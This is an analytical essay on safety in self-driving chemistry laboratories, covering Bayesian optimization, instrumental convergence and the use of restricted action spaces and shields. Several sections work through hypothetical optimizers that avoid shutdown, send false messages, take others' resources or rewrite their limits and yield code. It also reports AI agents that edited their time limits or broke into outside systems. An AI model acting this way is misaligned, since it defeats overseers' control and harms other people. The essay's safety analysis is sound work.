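# What Keeps Closed-Loop Laboratories Safe: Restricted Actions or Narrow Objectives

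## How a closed-loop laboratory chooses experiments, and what might keep it safe

A closed-loop laboratory combines automated equipment with an algorithm that uses the results of past experiments to choose the next one. Chemists and materials scientists, who also call it a self-driving laboratory, use it mostly to find good recipes, such as the temperature that gives the most product or the gas mixture in which a film grows best. Pumps and heaters carry out a recipe, an instrument measures the result, and software turns the measurement into a number that the algorithm uses to pick the next recipe. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) adds to the definition that the laboratory does this "within a defined experimental domain", and traces the design to Eve, a machine built for the early stages of drug discovery.

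A closed-loop laboratory acts on the physical world to raise a number, often with nobody approving each step. Much of the theory of AI risk concerns systems like this, which may seek money, computing power or less interference because these could help them raise the number further. Reaction optimizers don't do this, and few chemists would expect them to, but it is harder to say why. The algorithm has a fixed, narrow objective, a short list of permitted actions, experiments that mostly don't affect one another, and a very simple model of the world, and any of these might be the reason. Which changes to a laboratory are harmless depends on which one it is. Engineers can give the algorithm more equipment or a purchasing account without much thought if the narrow objective is what keeps it safe, but not if its safety depends on the short list of actions.

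### The reactor

Suppose a chemist wants to make a compound in a flow reactor, a heated tube in which the starting materials react as pumps push them through. The algorithm controls four settings, each with ten evenly spaced levels. Temperature runs from 60 to 150 °C, and residence time, which is how long the mixture stays in the tube, runs from 5 to 50 minutes. The reagent ratio, which is the amount of one starting material relative to the other, runs from 1.0 to 2.8, and the catalyst loading runs from 0.5 to 5 percent. There are 10,000 possible recipes, and the chemist has time and material for 40 experiments.

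The loop's objective is the quantity it is built to increase. Here, that is the yield, the product obtained as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could give. The action space is the set of outputs the algorithm can produce, in this case the 10,000 recipes. The algorithm has no output for ordering more catalyst or continuing after experiment 40.

Real campaigns look much like this. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a light-driven flow reaction whose variables include catalyst loading and residence time. The campaign has a budget of 20 successful experiments. Six were picked in advance on chemical grounds, and the algorithm chooses the other 14 one at a time because the robot can run only one at a time.

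### One round of Bayesian optimization

At an hour per run, testing every recipe in the reactor would take almost 14 months. Most closed-loop laboratories avoid this with Bayesian optimization, which fits a probabilistic model to past results and uses it to pick the next setting to try. It suits problems where each trial is slow or expensive. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) gives its usual range as fewer than about 20 variables and at most a few hundred trials. A campaign starts with some recipes spread over the whole range, perhaps eight of the 40. The laboratory then repeatedly fits the model, scores the untested recipes, runs the one with the highest score, and adds the result to the data.

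The model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the reaction, which is impractical to test with every recipe. For any recipe, it predicts a yield and gives a standard deviation, which measures how far off the prediction could be. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which starts from an assumed average yield, an assumed spread around that average, and a rule (the kernel) for how strongly the yields of two recipes are correlated. The kernel assigns similar recipes a high correlation because they should give similar yields. The prediction for an untested recipe is a weighted mix of the assumed average and the measured yields, and more similar recipes get more weight. The uncertainty is the assumed spread minus the reduction from the measurements.

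A single result shifts the model's predictions and reduces their uncertainty much more for similar recipes than for distant ones. Suppose the assumed average yield is 50, the assumed standard deviation is 15, and the only experiment so far gave a yield of 71, measured without error. For a similar recipe, with a correlation of 0.8 to the tested one, the prediction moves four-fifths of the way from 50 to 71, to 66.8, and the standard deviation falls to 9. For a distant recipe, with a correlation of 0.2, the prediction rises only to 54.2 and the standard deviation falls only to 14.7.

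A prediction is not yet a choice. The algorithm also needs an acquisition function, a formula that scores each candidate experiment by its predicted result and uncertainty. The most common one is expected improvement, which Močkus proposed in 1975. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose exactly one experiment remains, and the chemist must then settle on one of the tested recipes. If the new yield beats the best so far, the gain is the difference; if it doesn't, the gain is zero, because the chemist can fall back on the old best. Expected improvement is the average of that gain over all the yields that the surrogate considers possible, weighted by their probability. For a Gaussian prediction the average has an exact formula, which *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, gives in a form equivalent to this:

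EI = σ × [φ(z) + z × Φ(z)], where z = (μ − best) / σ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ is its standard deviation, and "best" is the highest yield so far. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z.

Suppose the reactor is halfway through its budget and the best yield so far is 71. Candidate A is a small variation on the best recipe, with a predicted yield of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. Candidate B is in a part of the range that the campaign has hardly tested, with a predicted yield of 66 and a standard deviation of 10. For A, z is (70 − 71) / 2, or −0.5. For B, it is (66 − 71) / 10, which is also −0.5. The bracket in the formula is therefore about 0.198 for both, and the scores differ only because of the standard deviation in front of it. A scores 0.40 and B scores 1.98, so the loop runs B even though its predicted yield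 is lower.

A and B each have about a 31 percent chance of beating 71, but B would probably beat it by a larger margin. A will almost never reach 75, while B has about an 8 percent chance of passing 80. If the standard deviation at B were 5 instead of 10, B's score would fall to about 0.42, nearly equal to A's.

Then the equipment runs B. If the yield is 58, the record stays at 71, the predictions for recipes near B drop, and A, if it is far enough from B to be unaffected, still scores 0.40. If the yield is 78, the record rises to 78 and A's score falls to about 0.00001. In either case, the algorithm refits the surrogate and starts the next round. Besides the assumptions in the kernel, the algorithm has only a table of at most 40 rows, each holding four settings and a yield.

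*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) gives a practical warning that defining the objective can matter more than choosing the algorithm, because the method can optimize only the quantity that the surrogate receives. If a chemist cares about purity but supplies only yield, the loop will sacrifice purity for yield without any sign that something has gone wrong.

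### Real campaigns

*A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboChem-Flex, a laboratory platform that shows how well the method works on real chemistry. In one campaign it adjusted eight settings for a light-driven reaction: concentration, the amounts of three reagents, residence time, light intensity, and the choice of catalyst and of oxidant. The objective gave high yield nine times the weight of short residence time. After 15 starting experiments, the loop chose 35 more, and by the 13th of those it had found conditions that gave a 71 percent yield in two minutes. A larger run under the same conditions gave 70 percent. An earlier published procedure had also reached 71 percent, but took five hours.

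After the 13th run, the loop moved away from its best recipe and ran its remaining experiments in unexplored regions. Its acquisition function added a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted result, and a rule raised the multiplier when three runs in a row gave similar yields. The higher multiplier favored experiments with uncertain results, though an onlooker might take the change for a decision to double-check.

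Another RoboChem-Flex campaign, which swapped hydrogen atoms for deuterium, found its best recipe at the upper limit of the permitted range. Pilon and colleagues remark that a stronger lamp or a longer reaction might have done better. The algorithm could score only recipes inside the range, which did not include a stronger lamp, so it was up to the chemists to notice that possibility and act on it.

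Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, searched a grid close in size to the reactor's, with 12,036 combinations of solvent, reagents, catalyst, temperature and starting material. They ran three versions of the optimizer, two of which reached more than 80 percent conversion for each of four starting materials within 23 experiments, about 0.2 percent of the grid. They had set the limits beforehand. The temperature could not exceed the solvent's boiling point, and the search stopped for each starting material once its conversion passed 80 percent. An operator also remained part of the loop, loading chemicals and reading the instrument's output between rounds.

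### Adam, a loop that tests hypotheses

Some closed-loop laboratories, called robot scientists, choose experiments to test hypotheses, not only to improve a measured quantity. The best-known is Adam, which Ross King and colleagues presented in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam studied yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. The enzymes had to exist because the reactions they drive take place in yeast.

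*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam chose and ran its experiments. Adam's software held a logical model of yeast metabolism. For each enzyme with no known gene, it looked up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene makes that enzyme. The software then deduced from the model that, if the hypothesis was right, a yeast strain lacking the gene should grow differently when a certain nutrient was present. Robot arms prepared the cultures, plate readers tracked their growth, and a statistical analysis confirmed or rejected the hypothesis. Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them.

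Adam seems closer than the flow reactor to something with a mind of its own, but it has the same parts. It has an objective, which *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes as identifying all the missing genes at the lowest total cost. Its actions are combinations of yeast strains, nutrients and growth media. Its model is larger than a Gaussian process and still covers only metabolism, which led to at least one error. Adam concluded that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase. The gene is also involved in regulating metabolism, and this could explain the same growth pattern, but the model had no place for that kind of regulation. (The gene may turn out to do both jobs.)

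### Harm as a means and harm by accident

"Safe" can mean two things here, and the arguments for one do not carry over to the other.

Some harms would help the objective. For example, the reactor's algorithm might reach a higher yield in the end if it could redirect a delivery of catalyst from the group next door, or keep a technician from ending the campaign at experiment 40. Such harm is "sought" because it is a means to the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists acquiring resources and skills among the first steps that a rogue AI might take, and the thesis of instrumental convergence holds that many different final goals give reason to take such steps. Sought harm makes the safety of closed-loop laboratories a puzzle, because the loop plainly has an objective that more resources would serve.

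A fire is different because it does nothing for the yield. Suppose the loop tries a hot, slow recipe, and a solid forms and blocks the tube. The pressure climbs, a joint gives way and the solvent ignites. This happens because the objective includes only yield. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general pattern, in which an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment effectively gives no weight to the rest. Its example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in the way.

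The vase looks like a borderline case, since the robot gains by taking the short route. One can settle such cases by asking whether the system would do worse on its objective if the harm were undone and all else stayed the same. The robot would do just as well if the vase were unbreakable, so the breakage is incidental. The fire is incidental too, because a fireproof reactor would give the same yields. But taking the neighbours' catalyst was a means, because the loop would lose the experiments that the catalyst made possible if somebody returned it.

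People who build these laboratories worry mainly about incidental harm. A laboratory could burn down even if no harm is sought. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) describes accidents that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures. The algorithms do not always reflect that worry. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) studies how a loop can learn to avoid experiments that fail. It assumes that a failure is "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and points to a separate branch of the field, safe Bayesian optimization, for cases where that assumption doesn't hold.

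### Four candidate explanations

Each part of the loop offers an explanation of why the reactor does not seek resources or resist being switched off.

- The objective is narrow and fixed: the algorithm scores recipes by yield alone, and nothing in the score rewards money, influence or survival.
- The action space is small: every output is a list of four settings for fixed equipment, and no such list buys catalyst or locks a door.
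- Nothing carries over: each experiment leaves the reactor as it was, so no choice made now can widen the choices available later.
- The model is limited: the surrogate relates four settings to a yield and contains no suppliers, technicians or computers, so no calculation with it could show that controlling them would help.

The explanation from carry-over concerns only physical conditions that persist from one experiment to the next, such as a fouled tube or an empty bottle. It does not cover data, which also carry over because each result affects the next choice. When no such physical condition persists, choosing experiments is close to a bandit problem, a repeated choice in which the same options return each round. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes many existing laboratories this way, but not those whose experiments consist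 of several dependent steps.

Some writers who worry a great deal about AI in general support the limited model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that narrow systems, even those that outperform people in their own field, are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

All four explanations are plausible, but the reactor has all four features, so its good behaviour is no evidence for one explanation over the others. Telling them apart requires changing one part of the loop while holding the other three fixed. One test would replace yield with the laboratory's annual profit but keep the four settings. Another would keep yield but let the algorithm send purchase orders as well. A third would let residue from each run build up in the tube and alter the next run, and a fourth would replace the Gaussian process with a model that can predict what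 the staff will do. If a reason to seek resources appears after one of these changes, the part that changed had been preventing it.

If no such reason appears, the part may still matter, because it and another part might each be enough alone, just as a door with both a lock and a bolt stays shut when only one is undone. So we also need to ask what each part would rule out if the others gave no protection. The parts are also not fully independent, since widening the actions can widen the model. An algorithm that can send purchase orders needs a surrogate that takes orders as an input, and after enough orders that surrogate will have learned something about how catalyst deliveries affect yield.

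## What a narrow, fixed objective does and does not prevent

Many chemists would probably pick the narrow objective from the four explanations, but "narrow" covers several properties that have different effects. An objective can concern a single quantity. It can be fixed, so that the algorithm cannot change it. It can have a maximum, beyond which nothing counts as better, and a deadline, after which nothing affects the score. An objective can have some of these properties without the others. For example, "Make as many paperclips as possible", a well-known dangerous goal in the literature on AI, concerns one quantity and never changes, but it has no maximum and no deadline.

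### Which properties the reactor has

The reactor's objective is a single quantity, yield. The RoboChem-Flex objective that combined yield with residence time also counts as one quantity here, because the algorithm received the two as a single weighted number.

The algorithm cannot change its objective, because it outputs only lists of four settings and no such list rewrites the formula. The chemist can still rewrite the formula between campaigns. If she switches it from yield to purity, the software will optimize purity from then on, and nothing in it blocks the switch.

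Yield has a maximum of 100 percent, but that maximum doesn't determine when the loop stops. Suppose the best yield so far is 97 and an untested recipe has a predicted yield of 90 with a standard deviation of 5. Its expected improvement is still about 0.18, so the loop will run it if nothing else scores higher. Schilter and colleagues set a stopping point by ending the search for each starting material at 80 percent conversion.

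It is less clear whether the deadline is part of the objective. The campaign ends after 40 experiments, but that limit is in the program that runs the campaign, not in the formula for yield. The chemist could have put a deadline into the objective itself by defining the score as the best yield measured by six o'clock on Friday. The difference hardly matters for an algorithm that can output only recipes, because it can't change either limit. It matters a great deal if the algorithm can get a limit lifted, because a 41st experiment could raise a score that has no deadline, but an experiment on Saturday couldn't raise a score that counts only yields measured by Friday.

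### The paperclip argument

The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In the example, well-meaning programmers make a mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

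An entry on the forum LessWrong describes a similar scenario and tentatively attributes it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Somebody asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The machine converts the solar system into computing hardware for the task, killing humanity in the process. This goal is even more modest than making paperclips, since a single proof would complete it.

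The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalized the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which holds that AI systems will tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk on the same subject, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers are very careful, will resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. According to a later text, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), the robot would want resources because it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors.

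*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The paper argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals would help with a wide range of final goals.

For paperclips, the argument has five steps:

1. The agent has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and the goal doesn't change.
2. More metal, energy and machinery would mean more paperclips.
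3. The agent has actions that would get it those things.
4. The agent can predict that those actions would lead to more paperclips.
5. Nothing but paperclips counts, so no damage done along the way counts against an action.

The first and last steps of the argument describe a narrow, fixed objective, so narrowness is one of its premises and can't rebut it. The reactor satisfies both steps, with yield in place of paperclips. It also satisfies the second, because more catalyst would allow more experiments and so, probably, a better recipe. It fails the third because no list of settings can obtain catalyst, and the fourth because its surrogate model doesn't represent suppliers.

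Bostrom takes the third step for granted in his 2003 paper, supposing that the first superintelligence might be "able to bring about almost any possible outcome". He also concedes that people may be able to build specialized superintelligences that can think only about certain problems. That restriction would limit what the system can think about without changing its goal.

Having a fixed goal makes the paperclip maker more dangerous. Bostrom adds that it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal", because it will make more paperclips in the future if it keeps the goal. He also offers this reasoning as reassurance, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not want to become unfriendly. Whether it is good for an agent to defend its goal therefore depends on what the goal is. The reactor's objective is fixed in a weaker and more convenient sense, because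 the algorithm can't change it and doesn't stop the chemist from changing it.

### Why a cap may not help

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that even telling an AI to make exactly one million paperclips may not limit what it does. His reason, quoted in *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the AI can never be quite sure it has made the million, because it may have hallucinated them or have false memories. Continuing to act may therefore always have a higher expected utility than halting. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post from 2014, gives the book's version with only ten paperclips.

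Suppose a laboratory agent with many possible actions has to find a recipe whose true yield is at least 80 percent. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it is now 99 percent sure that it has succeeded. Another round of checks would expose nine out of ten failures, and the agent could then find a better recipe, which raises its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent. A second round raises it to 99.99 percent. Each gain is a tenth of the one before but never zero, while halting gains nothing, so the agent has a reason to get more instruments to check with if it can.

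A small penalty is enough to end the repeated checks. If each round takes 0.0005 off the score, the first two rounds are worthwhile because they gain 0.009 and 0.0009, but the third would gain only 0.00009, so the agent stops. However, a capped goal usually doesn't penalize the means the agent uses. A designer can add penalties, but only for means she has thought of, and a penalty for using reactor time does not discourage the agent from taking somebody else's instruments.

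The reactor's algorithm doesn't repeatedly check its results, but this has little to do with its goal. If the surrogate treats measurements as free of error, the standard deviation of a tested recipe is zero, and so is its expected improvement. The loop therefore never reruns its best recipe to confirm the result. An agent would check forever only if its model allowed for errors in its own instruments and memory.

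*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* argues that a deadline works where a cap alone fails. If the task is to deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes, after ten minutes the agent has either done it or not, and no amount of checking can change the result. The essay extends this to a goal that restarts each year, such as making exactly ten million paperclips. Seizing the Earth to recount this year's paperclips could provoke human resistance, which would threaten next year's. After thousands of recounts, according to the essay, resistance is a bigger risk than a remaining counting error. This argument is shakier than the first because it depends on the agent being weak enough for resistance to matter.

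### Letting the optimizer buy, write and program

The next test keeps the objective the same and widens the actions. The optimizer still has to find the highest yield, but besides choosing recipes it can send messages, buy reagents and write code. What would now help it find a higher yield?

- **Buying.** Purer starting materials or a better catalyst might raise the yield of every recipe, and more catalyst would allow more experiments. The optimizer could also order the stronger lamp that might have helped the RoboChem-Flex deuterium campaign.
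- **Messages.** The optimizer could ask the chemist for another 40 experiments, ask the group next door for catalyst, or ask a technician to put off maintenance. A false message would serve the yield as well as a true one, provided that the recipient believed it.
- **Code.** The optimizer could remove the 40-experiment limit, widen the temperature range, or take computing time from other users to fit a better model. It could also alter the program that calculates the yield, which would raise the number without improving the chemistry.

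A rough calculation shows how much extra experiments improve the result. Suppose yields across all the recipes follow a bell curve with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points, and the loop picks recipes at random. The best yield will then average about 78 percent after 20 experiments, 82 percent after 40, and 86 percent after 80. If the campaign is planned for 40 experiments, a technician who ends it at 20 lowers the expected best yield by about four points, and a message that secures another 40 raises it by about four. The optimizer therefore has an incentive to stay switched on, although its objective contains nothing about survival.

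The gains do shrink. Even 400 experiments would add only about 12 points to the original 82, and no resource can push the yield past 100, whereas a paperclip maker has no such maximum. The maximum limits how much the optimizer could gain by taking things from other people, and a designer could use this by also penalizing the optimizer for causing trouble. But the current objective penalizes only lost yield, so a gain of one point is enough reason for the optimizer to take things from others.

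An optimizer acts on these reasons only if it can discover them, and a Gaussian process over four settings could not. But the objective is still yield, worded exactly as before, and it now favors holding off the technician, so the yield objective never ruled this out.

### The case for bounded tasks

Someone who thinks the objective is what matters has a good answer to this test, which is that it used an objective without a deadline. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no use for new technology or a hoard of resources, because getting them would only delay the milk. (*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* objects that the agent might deliver the milk first and then convert the Earth into computers to confirm it, which is why the essay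 prefers ten minutes to "as soon as possible".)

Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, within limits on time and resources. Together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, and none of them would need a long-range goal of its own. A reaction optimizer fits this description well, since it takes a task from a chemist, runs its allotted 40 experiments, and reports a recipe.

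The deadline weakens the incentive to acquire equipment or avoid being switched off. If the score is the best yield by six o'clock on Friday, a lamp that arrives on Monday can't improve it, and neither can staying switched on over the weekend. Bostrom derives self-preservation from a final goal "that extends some way into the future", so an objective that ends soon gives little reason for it. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make investing in infrastructure less worthwhile than getting on with the job.

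But a deadline only removes an agent's reasons for actions that would take too long to help it. On Wednesday, the catalyst next door would still help, and so would a false message that postpones Thursday's maintenance. Similarly, an agent that only has to fetch milk quickly has a reason to take the last quart from another shopper's basket. Software makes the problem worse because an agent can change a line of code or send an email in seconds.

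The chemist could define the score more narrowly, as the best yield by Friday using only the catalyst on her own shelf and sending no messages to technicians. That would work for the catalyst and the messages, but it turns her objective into a list of forbidden means, each of which she has to think of in advance. The original reactor requires less foresight for the same result, because its outputs never included any of those means.

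### Objections to instrumental convergence

Several philosophers argue that something being useful to an agent doesn't mean the agent will pursue it. If they are right, the widened optimizer may be less worrying than it looks. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of Gallow's ends, but which Gallow is unlikely to attempt because it would take a great deal of time and probably fail.

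To test the second claim, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks what we should expect her to choose. In any single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to choose either, however they differ. If there are more than two acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. When she makes a series of decisions, she is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later.

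A simple example explains the bias towards keeping desires. Suppose Sia will get one of two prizes. If she changes her desires, she will certainly take the first. If she keeps them, she can take whichever prize she now likes better. She is therefore comparing the better of two outcomes in which she keeps her desires with a third in which she changes them and gets the first prize. If her liking for each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, the better of the two has a two-in-three chance of beating the third.

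Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. The bias towards options that leave more choices for later can even favor danger. Suppose that Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play than to stop.

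These results concern an agent whose goals we don't know, but the chemist knows exactly what her optimizer's objective is. That objective, yield, plainly favors more catalyst, so it doesn't matter whether random desires would. Gallow's point about tradeoffs still applies. An optimizer that spends an hour requesting catalyst may lose an hour of experiments, and the request may then not be worthwhile. But software can often write the message while the reactor is running, so it may lose almost no time.

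Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, holds arguments for catastrophe to a still higher standard. They must show that agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the formal power-seeking theorems establish this. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too.

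Applied to a laboratory, this example counts against relying on a narrow objective for safety. Thorstad's other values keep the bank safe, but an optimizer that scores only yield has no other values. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* similarly explains that people don't recount their paperclips forever because they have other things to do with the time. On this account, narrowing an agent's objective removes the restraint that its other goals would provide.

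Thorstad argues that systems built on language models may not take narrow instructions literally, because they absorb a good deal of human morality from their training text. When asked whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence for the claim, although a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a task. The argument doesn't apply to the reactor, whose objective is a formula. Thorstad accepts that goals could go badly wrong if designers had to write them into agents as simple instructions.

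An optimizer that talks a technician out of maintenance is still far from disempowering humanity, and four extra percentage points of yield would not justify the attempt. But a chemist deciding whether to give the optimizer control of a purchasing account has to worry about much smaller harms.

Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using a model of an agent that maximizes expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over the final outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, and will almost certainly do so if it extends the range in every direction.

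Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and then the ranking can fail. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 percent chance, with the other nine at about 8 percent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where that outcome has a 25 percent chance instead of 11. Neither position is more powerful in a way that lets us predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may be rather uninformative about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and costly.

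A laboratory belongs in the crowded world, but the simplest of Tarsney's results still applies to the widened optimizer if we assume that it maximizes expected yield and that the new outputs take nothing away from the old ones. The optimizer can still choose any recipe it could choose before, so adding the purchasing account can't lower the best expected yield available to it, and will raise it whenever some purchase would help. The critics have weakened a prediction about agents with unknown goals, but when the goal and the set of actions are known, we can check directly what would help.

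### Software agents with narrow tasks

Some agents have already had narrow tasks and open-ended actions. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system in which language models write code, run machine-learning experiments and draft papers about them. When some experiments exceeded the time limit Sakana had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit was not part of the task, just as the reactor's limit of 40 experiments is not part of the definition of yield, and the ability to edit files gave the system a way to change it. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake.

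These cases are good evidence that a narrow task is not enough to keep an agent within the bounds its designers intended. They are much weaker evidence that a wide range of actions is the cause, because these agents also have far richer models than a laboratory optimizer. A language model has been trained on text about time limits, file permissions and passwords, and it can predict that changing one line will let an experiment keep running. A Gaussian process with access to the same files would have no representation of what they were for. A fairer comparison would put a language model in charge of the flow reactor and let it output only the four settings: temperature, residence time, reagent ratio and catalyst loading. The model would still have information about suppliers and technicians, but it could act on that information only by choosing those settings.

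## What follows from being able to output only settings for fixed equipment

How well a restriction to four settings protects people depends on what happens to those settings between the algorithm and the pumps.

### From a recipe to the pumps

*La Agente Óptima* records a RoboChem-Flex recipe at several stages. The first recipe was a list of seven entries: a catalyst and its amount, an oxidant and its amount, the amount of a third reagent, light at 50 percent, and a residence time of 30 minutes. An optimizer that can only fill in these seven entries cannot write an email or code.

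A campaign program turned the list into a request to the laboratory. It converted 30 minutes to 1,800 seconds and added values that stay the same in every run, such as the volume of liquid. The request then went to RoBridge, a program on the robot's computer that compares each value with the equipment's limits. RoBridge rejects any name it doesn't recognize and any light setting other than 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, because the lamp accepts no others. In the chemist's reactor, a request for 400 °C would stop at this point.

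A request that passes goes to the driver, the program that operates the devices. The RoboChem-Flex driver builds each run out of small tasks, such as filling a syringe or moving a reagent out of a vial. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layer for laboratories run by AI agents. Engineers write and review the driver's commands in advance, and an agent can call them during an experiment but can't rewrite them. If no command opens the gas line, no permitted request can open it, whatever combination of values the agent chooses.

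The pumps and heaters come last, and they can work only with what is physically there. A pump may draw from the vial labelled "catalyst", but RoBridge can't detect what that vial contains, so it won't start a campaign until a technician has logged in at the robot's computer and confirmed the contents.

RoboChem-Flex originally lacked this separation because its optimizer ran in the same process as the robot's control software, where code can usually call any function in the program. The optimizer never made improper calls because nobody had written it to make them. Relying on that is adequate for a fixed Bayesian optimizer, but it would be reckless with a language model that writes its own code.

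### The reachability argument

Call the set of permitted recipes X. For each recipe x in X, let h(x) be the expected harm of running it once, and let p(x) be the probability that the algorithm picks it. Then, with the sum and the maximum taken over X,

expected harm of the next experiment = Σ p(x) × h(x) ≤ max h(x)

The sum is a weighted average of the h(x) values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The objective affects p(x) but not h(x), so this limit is the same whether the algorithm is optimizing for yield, profit or something malicious. The limit also doesn't depend on how capable the algorithm is.

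Suppose the worst recipe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting the tube, and a burst costs $2,000. The expected harm is then at most $2 per experiment, or $80 over a campaign of 40. An algorithm optimizing for damage would reach that limit by picking the worst recipe every time, while one optimizing for yield might never pick it.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, apply the same reasoning more generally. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call it isolation, meaning that the AI can influence the world only through a few intended channels and can't cause an unacceptable outcome through any of them. They rate the approach strong for practicality and weak for scalability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates "actuation-limited" claims, such as that a system can't send direct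 commands to industrial equipment, from "goal-limited" claims, such as that it has no persistent goals. A safety case for a closed-loop laboratory can't claim that the system sends no commands to equipment, because sending them is the system's purpose. It can claim only that every command is in X.

### What the argument assumes

**Something outside the optimizer enforces X.** Chen and colleagues list settings outside an instrument's operating range among the common failures of these laboratories, and describe several ways to handle such limits. Software can filter out bad recipes, the optimizer can treat the limits as part of its problem, or it can learn from failures which recipes are feasible. Only a separate filter will still work if somebody replaces the optimizer with a hostile one. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that chose measurements for a chemical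 screen. The agent could not reach the instrument directly or change the campaign's limits, and nothing ran until a researcher approved the campaign.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a formal version of such a filter, called a shield. The shield either gives a learning algorithm a list of safe actions before each choice or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. The safety guarantee depends very little on how the algorithm works. However, the designers need a simplified model of the environment that includes everything dangerous the real one can do. A chemist would therefore need to know which recipes are dangerous before the campaign starts.

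**The filter's protection depends on the equipment working as specified.** *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) treats an agent's action as the signal that leaves its computer, and counts the motors and sensors as part of the environment. On that view, the filter restricts only signals. If a temperature sensor reads 40 °C low, a permitted request for 150 °C may heat the tube to 190 °C. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a control system with several layers of checks. Its formal model does not cover failed sensors or unknown reactions, and it requires a safe shutdown in those cases.

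The condition of the equipment can also change from hour to hour. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) traces many safety risks to programs that run without checking the devices' current state. One example is a machine for sealing sample plates, whose metal surfaces can stay hot after use. An otherwise correct program can cause a burn if it runs while those surfaces are still hot.

The formula becomes more complicated when an optimizer has information about the equipment that the chemist lacks. Suppose one of two valves is stuck, each is equally likely to be the stuck one, and half of the recipes use each valve. Running a recipe through the stuck valve costs $2,000, so the chemist calculates an expected harm of $1,000 for every recipe. An optimizer with data identifying the stuck valve can exceed that limit by choosing only recipes that use it, causing $2,000 of damage every time. The chemist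 therefore has to calculate h(x) for the worst condition in which the laboratory would still run the recipe.

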